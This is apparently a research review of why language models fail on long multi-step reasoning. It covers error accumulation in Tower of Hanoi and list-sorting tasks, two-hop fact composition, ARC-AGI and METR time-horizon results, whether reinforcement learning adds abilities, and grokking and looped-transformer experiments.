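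Cut-off answers can still make a model look worse at reasoning than it is. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (2026) examined 45 attempts by three reasoning models at 15 competition problems. Eight of the 11 errors were sound approaches that hit the output limit. In two others, the models independently made the same invalid step and reached the same wrong answer. With only 11 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share caused by cut-offs runs from 48% to 91%, but even 48% would be enough to distort comparisons of accuracy at different lengths.

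Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, although he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. The programs show that the models could state the algorithm, but the models could have recalled the code from their training data rather than worked it out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

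### How small errors become a collapse

If a model that knows the algorithm gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, then its chance of completing T moves is

P(success) = pᵀ

At 99.9% accuracy per move, a ten-disk solution succeeds 0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36% of the time. Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so a graph of accuracy against the number of disks can drop steeply even though the error rate per move never changes:

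| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 1.7% |

The accuracy of a model that lacks the algorithm should instead drop at the size where its memorised solutions end, even if it makes almost no errors below that size. Its first error should tend to come at the same kind of step, for example when a disk that was not in the shorter puzzles has to move. Slips at a constant rate would be scattered through the solution, and one slip would not make the next more likely.

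Shojaee and colleagues argue that chance errors did not cause DeepSeek-R1's collapse, because the model also collapsed at temperature zero. However, this setting removes only the randomness in choosing a token, so the model will still make a mistake if it has miscalculated and its most likely token is wrong.

The shape of the curve is a better argument against a constant error rate per move. Suppose Claude's near-perfect score on five disks was 95%. A constant error rate would then give 0.95^(255/31) ≈ 66% on eight disks, but its actual accuracy was close to zero. Either errors became more frequent as the solution grew longer, or the model changed its method.

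### Noise that builds up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a reason for errors to become more frequent. At each step of a repetitive task, the model should attend to only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. In their model, these small errors add up over the length of the task, c, and the output becomes wrong when their total size crosses a threshold. They treat the total error as a set of q random numbers, each with a typical size proportional to c. When q is 2, their formula simplifies to

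accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise. Accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks and then falls quickly. If it is 95% at 31 moves, this version of the formula predicts about 4% at 255, which is much closer to Claude's result than 66%.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not work, and gave the models a simple rule for finding the disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed and followed the predicted curve, while the formula for independent errors fitted their data poorly.

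The exception was ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors varied erratically with the length of the numbers. When the prompt made it follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy followed the curve. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, its errors came from its choice of method as well as from mistakes in carrying it out.

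A good fit does not prove that noise in attention is the cause, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and a version in which the noise grows more slowly fitted about as well. However, an intervention supports the idea. When prompted to rewrite numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

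These results also offer another explanation for an influential earlier finding. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues represented multi-step problems as graphs, with a point for each intermediate result, and found that language models did badly as the graphs grew. They proposed that a model matches parts of the graph to calculations from its training data and combines them without learning the general procedure, which became known as subgraph matching. Raju and Netrapalli retested two of the tasks, multiplication and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking any two neighbours. Accuracy on both followed their noise curve, even though the prompt for the second spelled out the algorithm.

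This weakens the case for subgraph matching in reasoning models but does not refute the original account. The models of 2023 did not have today's training in long chains of thought, which let a model compute more than its fixed number of layers otherwise could. Subgraph matching would also make accuracy fall with length, since a longer problem has more parts that training may not have covered. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what the training data contained.

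### Where the errors fall

In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. By move 23 it had lost track of the puzzle's state and tried to take disk 5 from the first peg, which the disk had left at move 16. It continued with illegal moves and announced at move 63 that it had finished. Seven disks need 127 moves, but six need 63, so the model may have been following a shorter solution that it remembered.

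Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, looked for such errors across 12 models and eight kinds of task. In their main task, a model must put a list in a given order by swapping neighbouring items, writing down the list after every swap. Accuracy fell below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 steps, depending on the model. GPT-4o solved 87.5% of problems with up to ten steps and 6.6% of those with more than 50.

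In the simple model that best fits GPT-4o's results, the error rate starts at 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. This model predicts 35% accuracy at 30 steps, and the observed accuracy was 34%. A constant error rate of 2% would have given about 55%.

Guo and colleagues call the underlying problem state drift. A typical case starts with the list 1, 3, 4, 2, 5. The model correctly decides to swap the second and third items, which should give 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, but writes 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. Every later step then starts from the wrong list. Misplaced items of this kind made up 35% of the failures they classified. In another 27% the model applied an operation wrongly, and in 21% it declared success too early.

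The errors also clustered, with an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Part of this difference could arise because errors are more common late in a solution and on harder problems, so the clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this more directly by giving models the knowledge and the plan they needed, so that only execution could fail. Models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but writing a chain of thought reduced it.

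Guo and colleagues infer a limit in the transformer architecture, partly because fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 correct solutions raised its accuracy on problems of more than 20 steps by only 0.9 percentage points. One small model and one modest dataset are weak evidence for such a general claim. Guo and colleagues also capped visible output at 8,192 tokens and did not record how often this cut off an answer, so truncation may account for part of the fall in accuracy on the longest problems. When the model wrote a wrong order, its hidden states may still have contained the right one, so the written lists cannot show whether state drift is a failure of representation or of readout.

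On ordinary mathematics problems, by contrast, many errors come early. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition problems and used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to find the first invalid step. More than 85% of the shifts from valid to invalid reasoning fell in the first 30% of the text. This figure exaggerates how early the errors came, because the model kept writing for a long time after going wrong, which lengthened the text. In more than 20% of the failed attempts, the model had a workable approach and left it by chance, since it reached the right answer when it restarted from just before the error.

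Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked instead at how uncertain a model was about each token. They trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from this uncertainty, using first the opening of the chain of thought and then longer stretches. They call a failure "committed" if the opening predicts it better than the whole text does, meaning that the model settled on a wrong path early. They call it "persistent uncertainty" if the prediction keeps improving to the end. Of 23 combinations of model and test, 14 showed the committed pattern and nine showed persistent uncertainty.

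The distinction is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. Thoria and colleagues defined committed cases as those in which the opening is more informative, so all 14 match that prediction by definition. In most of them, the opening's advantage was small enough to be chance. The problems came from standard tests and were not longer versions of one another. A committed failure would fit a wrong method or a shortcut better than a build-up of small errors, but uncertainty about tokens cannot show which method the model used.

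### Longer problems for models of 2026

Newer models can do more steps before they fail, but the collapse has not disappeared. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses a task in which the model uncovers a hidden rule one term at a time. Each term is true when three particular inputs out of 12 are all 1. The rule outputs 1 if an odd number of its active terms are true. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 new examples. It has to calculate the effect of the known terms on each example, remove that effect from the output, and then work out which three inputs explain what is left. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

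| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The experimenters supplied the correct earlier terms, so mistakes could not carry over. But finding even one term requires a long calculation. About half the known terms are active in each example, so finding the next one takes roughly 240 small operations with 15 known terms and 2,000 with 127. If a model used every example and a single error made its answer wrong, an accuracy of 99.8% per operation would give success rates of about 62% and 2%. These are close to Opus 4.8's results, although ten attempts give only a rough estimate for the shorter task.

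The results with code are strong evidence that the models had a suitable algorithm, because they had to write the program themselves and the training data is much less likely to contain a ready-made solution to this unusual task than to the Tower of Hanoi. Code could also help by making a model plan more carefully, so Koplow and colleagues tested this on two smaller Qwen3 reasoning models. After a model had solved one step with a program, the researchers left the program and its output in the prompt, turned off code execution and asked for the next term. The models could not carry out the program by hand. Accuracy fell to 0.2% in one model and 0.4% in the other, no better than guessing, and three chances to revise the answer did not help.

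## Comparisons across model sizes, families and training

Models from 2026 get further into a long problem before they fail than models from 2023 did. If that trend continues, reasoning failures may disappear as models grow. Testing this is difficult because it requires comparing models, which seldom differ in only one respect.

### What "scale" includes

A developer can enlarge a model's network, train it on more text or add more reinforcement learning. After training, the model can also spend more computation on each answer, usually by writing a longer chain of thought, or use tools such as a program interpreter. Some of these go together. Pretraining takes roughly

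6 × parameters × training tokens

arithmetic operations, so a larger network trained on the same text also gets more computation.

A new flagship model often has more parameters and more training data than its predecessor, and its developer may not publish either figure. A comparison between GPT-4o and a model of late 2026 can therefore show an improvement without identifying its cause. Members of one model family are easier to compare because they share their architecture, tokeniser and much of their training. The cleanest comparisons use the same trained model and change only how it runs, as Koplow and colleagues did when they let Opus 4.8 run code in the hidden-rule task.

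Comparisons between families have a different weakness. Models from several developers may make the same mistake because they all use the transformer architecture, or because they all learn to predict the next token from much the same web pages, books and code. The reversal curse, for instance, affects more than one family, and a limit of the shared architecture or a gap in the shared data could explain it equally well.

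### Mistakes that larger models catch

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, asked 13 models to complete partial solutions to grade-school problems, first with correct steps and then with an error in them. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets three times as many from a friend and gives half of the total away. The total is 42 + 14 = 56, but the flawed solution gave 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

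In another version of the test, the given steps were correct but switched to a different unit, such as seconds instead of minutes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy nine of the models lost:

| Model | Loss from a wrong calculation | Loss from a changed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 58 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 7 |
| Ministral 8B | 29 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25 | 20 |
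| Mistral Large (675B) | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 2 |

Larger models lose far less accuracy when the given steps contain a wrong calculation. The three Mistral models come closest to a comparison within one family, and their losses fall from 58 to 29 to 8 points as size increases. Gemma 3 4B correctly finished 95% of the problems when the given steps were right and 39% when they contained an error. It could do the remaining sums but did not check the earlier steps, so arithmetic was not the small models' main problem. Whether this is a failure of reasoning is debatable, because a model told to complete a solution may reasonably build on it. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash instead flagged the given figure as a likely typing error and recalculated it.

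*Fragile Thoughts* reports in its abstract that changing units causes losses of 20–30% even in the largest models. In its detailed results, however, those models lost between 1 and 8 points, and none of the losses was statistically significant by the study's own test. Aravindan and Kejriwal also warn that many of the questions ask only "how long" something takes, so a correct answer in seconds could be marked wrong. Other answers were clearly wrong, as when GPT-4o-mini was asked how many minutes David needs to wash his windows and answered 9,600, the number of seconds. Resistance to changed units does seem less closely related to model size than resistance to wrong sums, since GPT-5.2 lost about as much as Llama 3.1 8B when units were changed, but this is weak evidence that the failure persists as models grow.

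### Knowing two facts and joining them

Two-hop questions give a better view of what size does and doesn't change. Larger models know more facts, and this alone raises their scores. Leaving guesses and shortcuts aside,

two-hop accuracy = share of questions with both facts known × share of those joined correctly

Suppose a small model knows both facts needed for 25% of the questions and a large one for 80%, and each combines the facts correctly in 60% of those cases. Accuracy then rises from 15% to 48%, although the large model is no better at combining facts. The compositionality gap removes this effect because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions for which a model knows both facts, which is 40% for both models.

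In February 2024, Yang and colleagues measured the two hops separately inside models of different sizes. For the first hop, they checked whether a phrase such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" strengthened the internal trace of Stevie Wonder, and found that it did so more reliably in larger models. For the second, they altered the hidden states to strengthen that trace further and checked whether the model's answer moved towards the one it gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. This happened moderately more often than in a network with random parameters, where it happened half the time, but the rate was no higher in larger models. A few kinds of question had high rates at every size. For questions about the president of the country with a given anthem, the answer moved towards the direct one in 84%, 89% and 82% of cases in the three sizes, at the layer where the change worked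 best.

That November, a follow-up by Yang and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer through a shortcut. Without writing out any steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 8.4% of the remaining questions whose separate facts it knew, and GPT-4o answered 7.6%. Larger models in each family did only slightly better than smaller ones. The type of bridge entity, which links the two facts, mattered far more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both succeeded on more than 80% of questions when the bridge was a country, but on only about 6% when it was a year.

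Model size can't explain that contrast, because it appeared within a single model. A plausible reason is that writers often use countries to connect one fact to another (a city to its country, a country to its leader) and seldom use years that way. The model would then have had more training on second hops that start from countries. This fits the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues' small transformer could use a fact for the second hop only if that fact had appeared in that role during training.

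These models are old, and later findings partly differ. Yang and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which the compositionality gap did not shrink as models grew. Khandelwal and Pavlick later found that it did shrink, but only up to a point, and Redwood Research's results for GPT-5.5 show that reasoning without written steps has kept improving. Outsiders cannot tell whether parameters, data or training caused that improvement.

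### Error patterns within and between families

If increasing a model's size fixed some kinds of mistake but not others, large models should make a different mix of mistakes from small ones. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) had three small Qwen models and three small Llama models answer about 15,000 school and competition mathematics questions. GPT-4o-mini labelled what had gone wrong in each incorrect answer, and the researchers grouped the labels into about 20 kinds of mistake. They ranked these by frequency and compared the ranking with a much larger model's.

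| Small models | Large model | Rank correlation | Shared among the ten commonest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B to 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.91 | 9 |
| Llama, 1B to 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 9 |
| Llama, 1B to 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.46 | 4 |
| Qwen, 1.5B to 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.43 | 4 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both sides made the same mistakes in the same order of frequency, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini's labels nearly as well as they agreed with one another, so the labelling probably didn't create the pattern.

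The high correlations don't show that growth leaves the underlying weaknesses in place. If a small model makes 100 arithmetic slips and 50 misreadings, and a large one makes 10 and 5, the ranking is identical even though the large model makes 90% fewer errors. We would expect a stable ranking if scale reduced every kind of mistake at a similar rate. The stable ranking counts against the idea that growth removes one kind of failure and spares another, at least for the kinds that can be recognised from a written solution. A written solution may not reveal the underlying cause, since a shortcut and a missing representation could both produce what looks like a misreading.

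Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 are transformers of very similar design, but their rankings of common mistakes correlate only weakly. If the architecture determined which mistakes were common, the rankings should have matched better, so the low correlation points towards differences in data and training. Wu, He and colleagues suggest that models in the same family resemble each other because they share their architecture, tokeniser and training procedures, but this is a hypothesis, and they did not vary these factors one at a time.

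### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Some of the fastest progress has come on puzzles designed to defeat memorisation. The researcher François Chollet published the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before a change and one after, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the rules draw only on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task without training.

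In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al.) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3% on the benchmark of the same name. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Open models improved almost as much. In the foundation's yearly contest for systems that run offline on limited hardware, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

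The third set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover what each action does and what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best models scored below 1% in March. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November on the same standard set-up. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people need, so a player can score low by taking too many actions as well as by failing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

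These results challenge claims made in 2025 that language models could not handle unfamiliar puzzles, but they do not show that size was responsible. The clearest evidence on that point comes from ARC-AGI-1, where scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, despite an enormous increase in pretraining. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that an early version of o3 then reached 75.7%. The main change was reasoning training and the long chains of thought that came with it. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that models without reasoning still did poorly on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from 2019 in March 2026.

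Results from networks far smaller than language models support the same conclusion. Chollet and colleagues describe one with 7 million parameters that scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than o3. It refines its answer over up to 16 rounds and works only on such puzzles.

Several results come from running one trained model in two different ways. Parameters and training data are then constant, so the whole difference comes from the computation or memory available while it answers:

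| Model and test | First score | Second score | What changed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (early version), ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | 87.5% | 172 times the computation | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | A program that makes the model check and revise its answers, at 38 times the cost | Chollet and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | The model keeps its earlier reasoning, with summaries when it gets too long | OpenAI |
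| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 38.6% | 62.7% | Maximum instead of medium reasoning effort | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | The model keeps its earlier reasoning | ARC Prize |

The last three rows concern ARC-AGI-3, whose standard set-up deleted a model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh each time from a list of moves and a few brief notes. The set-up also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Part of the model's apparent inability to learn the rules therefore came from memory loss imposed by the test, much like the cut-off answers in the Tower of Hanoi tests.

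With the set-up unchanged, scores still rose from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The models themselves therefore improved, but OpenAI has not said how much of the gain came from size, data or reinforcement learning.

Training data may explain more of the progress than the puzzles' designers intended. ARC Prize reports that the early o3 was trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two sets. Its evidence is a solution in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC uses these colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model's training data clearly included such puzzles,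 but it is still unknown how many there were or how much they helped.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make this harder by keeping the scored games private and unlike any existing game, but developers can still learn from the public examples what sort of game to practise on. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading contest entries, which uses a 176-billion-parameter open model compressed to fit the hardware. The model writes and tests small programs for each puzzle and records confirmed and rejected rules in files, and some versions had extra reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that no single ingredient accounts for the score of 87% on ARC-AGI-2.

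ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model wrote the mechanics of each game as compact logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to keep track of the game and plan its moves. These rules are a causal model of the game, written as text. They probably influenced the moves, because scores were much lower when the set-up deleted the earlier reasoning, but deleting all of it cannot show which parts mattered.

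### Time horizons

Puzzles are a narrow test, so the evaluation group METR measures progress on work-like tasks, most of them in software. It times skilled people on each task and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

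Progress has also sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with roughly 110 now. He noted that much larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning had sped up progress in 2025 but had not produced a very large jump.

These estimates are inexact because they depend on modelling choices. METR (2026) found that correcting one error in its statistical model lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and warns that such choices matter more as models complete nearly all of the available tasks. But at the current pace, a 20% reduction equals only about five weeks of progress.

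A task that takes a person 27 hours involves many dependent steps, so models that complete one must be avoiding the collapse seen in the puzzle experiments or recovering from it. A model working on software can run its program, read the error message and correct the mistake, which the puzzle experiments usually did not allow. If it corrects most of its mistakes, the chance of success no longer falls as pᵀ, and a long task becomes feasible even if the error rate per step is unchanged. The time horizon therefore measures the model together with its tools, and a longer one does not imply that the model would do better without them.

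Models have improved unevenly across tasks, which size alone would not predict. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Gains have been largest in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, so the difference is one of degree.

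### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning produced much of the recent progress, it matters whether it gave the models new abilities or drew out existing ones. Yue and colleagues started the present dispute over this in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared pretrained models with their reinforcement-trained versions, across several families and sizes, and gave both many attempts at each problem. Their measure, called pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p per attempt,

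pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A made-up example shows why the choice of k matters. Suppose a pretrained model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any given attempt. With one attempt per problem it solves about 2, and with 256 attempts about 99. Reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 80% on half of the problems and reduces it to zero on the others. The trained model solves about 40 problems with one attempt each, but never more than 50 with any number of attempts.

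Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's lines of reasoning were all present in the original model, and that training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

When k is large, a model can get the right answer by luck. A model that guesses at random among 1,000 possible answers has a 23% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 256 tries, so a correct final answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning unless someone also checks the steps. Luck matters less in programming problems because a random program rarely passes the tests.

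A deeper difficulty is defining when a line of reasoning is "present" in a model, since a language model gives almost every text some probability, however small. If a solution depends on 20 unusual choices and the pretrained model makes each of them 30% of the time, it will produce the whole solution about once in 30 billion attempts. If training raises each probability to 95%, the solution appears more than a third of the time. The pretrained model could already make every choice, yet 256 attempts would practically never have produced the solution. Whether training "drew out" or "added" the ability depends on whether one considers the individual steps or the whole solution.

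*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a reply from June 2026, shows that training can raise the limit as Yue and colleagues measured it. The method has a model attempt problems repeatedly to find the ones it can barely solve or can't solve at all. A teacher then guides the model on those problems, and reinforcement learning makes the new approach reliable. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models all improved, both with one attempt per problem and with 256.

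This result conflicts less with the earlier finding than the paper's title suggests, because the guidance is new data. Reinforcement learning alone can only reward solutions that the model already produces occasionally, and the teacher supplied solutions that the model did not produce. The result agrees with the synthetic experiments that Hu and colleagues reviewed, where reinforcement learning also depended on skills from earlier training. On this evidence, a model can fail on a hard problem because it lacks a needed step, which calls for new data, or because it has every step but rarely combines them, which more practice can fix.

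Neither result settles what happened in the models behind the ARC-AGI and METR trends. Both studies used open models, whose pretrained versions anyone can sample. Outside researchers can't run the same comparison on GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI has not released its pretrained version.

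## Models trained from scratch on known data

Outsiders can't see GPT-6.2 Astra's training data, so when the model fails on a problem, they can't tell whether the data lacked the necessary facts or contained them in a form the model could not use. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on data they generate themselves. They know every example each model has seen, so they can leave out one kind of problem and check whether the model solves it anyway.

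In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small GPT model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model learned to predict the moves of an algorithm that had solved a million random boards. It then solved 99.9% of new random boards, which it can't have memorised because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. But it failed on a board that was one move from the solution, and on one that was already solved. It gave its wrong opening moves a probability of over 97%.

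Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data probably had no puzzle that started that close. The data did include a million final moves, one per solution, but each came after a long list of earlier moves. Training on more random boards would hardly help, since even a hundred million would include only about 33 that close to the solution.

### Facts in isolation and facts in use

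Two-hop questions show the same pattern. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, designed the experiment that later studies adapted. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts. A fact might be "Ann's boss is Bob" or "Bob's city is Leeds". The model saw all 40,000 facts on their own. It also saw two-hop examples, such as "the city of Ann's boss is Leeds", built from only 95% of the facts. The remaining 5%, the isolated facts, never appeared in a two-hop example.

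An eight-layer transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions, even when both facts had appeared in other two-hop examples. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it correctly answered nearly all of them. Researchers call this delay between fitting the training data and generalising from it "grokking". On questions that joined two facts that had never appeared in two-hop examples, the model made no progress in two million steps.

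Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. When the training data has 7.2 two-hop examples for each fact used in them, a model that memorises everything must store about 314,000 items (40,000 facts and 274,000 two-hop answers). A model that works in two steps stores at most 80,000, because it needs one copy of the facts in its lower layers for the first hop and another in its upper layers for the second. Training includes a small penalty on large parameters, which gradually moves the model towards the solution that stores less. A stronger penalty made this change happen sooner.

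This account also explains why the mix of data mattered more than the amount. With 18 two-hop examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the whole dataset at the same ratio left the delay about the same, and the model still could not use the isolated facts. Larger models needed fewer steps but showed the same pattern.

The model could use isolated facts in a different task, comparing two entities by attributes such as age. It looked up both ages at once in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. Its difficulty with two-hop questions was therefore specific to using an isolated fact as the second step.

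### What the upper layers learned

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with every combination of isolated facts and "practised" facts, those that had appeared in two-hop examples. This gave four sets of test questions:

| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
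| Practised | Isolated | almost 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% | 84% |

To find out why the second fact mattered so much, the researchers examined the hidden state for the bridge entity, which formed by layer 5. If a question asks for the city of Ann's boss, for example, the bridge entity is her boss, Bob, and the answer is his city, Leeds. They replaced the state for Bob with one formed while the model processed another fact, such as "Carl's brother is Bob". If the model represents Bob consistently, it should still answer "Leeds".

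Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong. Replacements from practised facts began to work at about the time the model learned to join two practised facts. Replacements from isolated facts began to work later, as the model learned to answer questions that began with an isolated fact. The matching times are only a correlation, but the successful replacements show directly that the second hop could start from Bob's state regardless of which fact had produced it. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the model was using that state.

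The fault therefore had to be in the second step. For isolated facts, the upper layers only had to output what the lower layers had looked up, but two-hop questions require the upper layers to do a lookup themselves. Zhang and colleagues checked this by blocking layers 6 to 8 from taking in information from the earlier token needed for a lookup. The model could still recall single facts, but its accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. A linear formula predicted the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers do more computation on two-hop questions.

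Training only layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts, in the form of hidden states, greatly improved accuracy on questions whose second fact was isolated, even though no two-hop training examples contained those facts. A cruder version fed ordinary token embeddings (the lists of numbers the model starts from) into the upper layers. It raised accuracy to nearly 100% when a practised fact came first and an isolated one second, but lowered it from over 80% to about 6% when the order was reversed.

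The looped transformer in the table avoids this extra training by running the same four layers twice, so any fact the layers can look up on the first pass is also available on the second. Another comparison in the paper gives the looped model lower scores, 80% when only the first fact was isolated and 60% when both were, so it is clearer that looping helps than how much it helps. A looped model with four layers in total correctly answered only about 10% of questions with two isolated facts, while deeper ones did much better. Extra layers helped once the design allowed the second step to work, although larger standard models had shown no such benefit.

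### A bridge in the wrong form

Looping did not solve a harder version of the task. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) created two separate groups of 500 entities and gave the model two-hop examples about only the first, so no entity in the second had served as a bridge. Their looped transformer correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first group and 8.3% about the second. It also had fewer two-hop examples per fact than the looped model of Zhang and colleagues (2 versus 7.2), so the lack of examples using the second group's entities as bridges may not be the only reason it did worse than that model.

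After the first pass, the hidden state identified the correct bridge with a probability of nearly 100% in both groups. The second pass still failed because the layers had learned to look up facts from clean token embeddings, and the hidden state only loosely resembled the bridge's embedding. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

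Fu and colleagues then mixed the hidden state with the embedding of the entity it represented, in roughly equal parts. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% in both groups without retraining, so the model must already have had the right bridge entity and second fact. Shi's experiment with edited facts in Qwen2.5 gave a similar result. Finding the right entity in a hidden state with a probe therefore doesn't show that later layers can use it.

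DiscoLoop builds this correction into the network. After each pass except the last, it adds a second term to the hidden state h:

h + α × normalised(p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

Here w₁, w₂, … are the embeddings of every token in the vocabulary, p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities the model currently assigns to them, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the model assigns nearly all the probability to Bob as the bridge, the added term is close to Bob's embedding.

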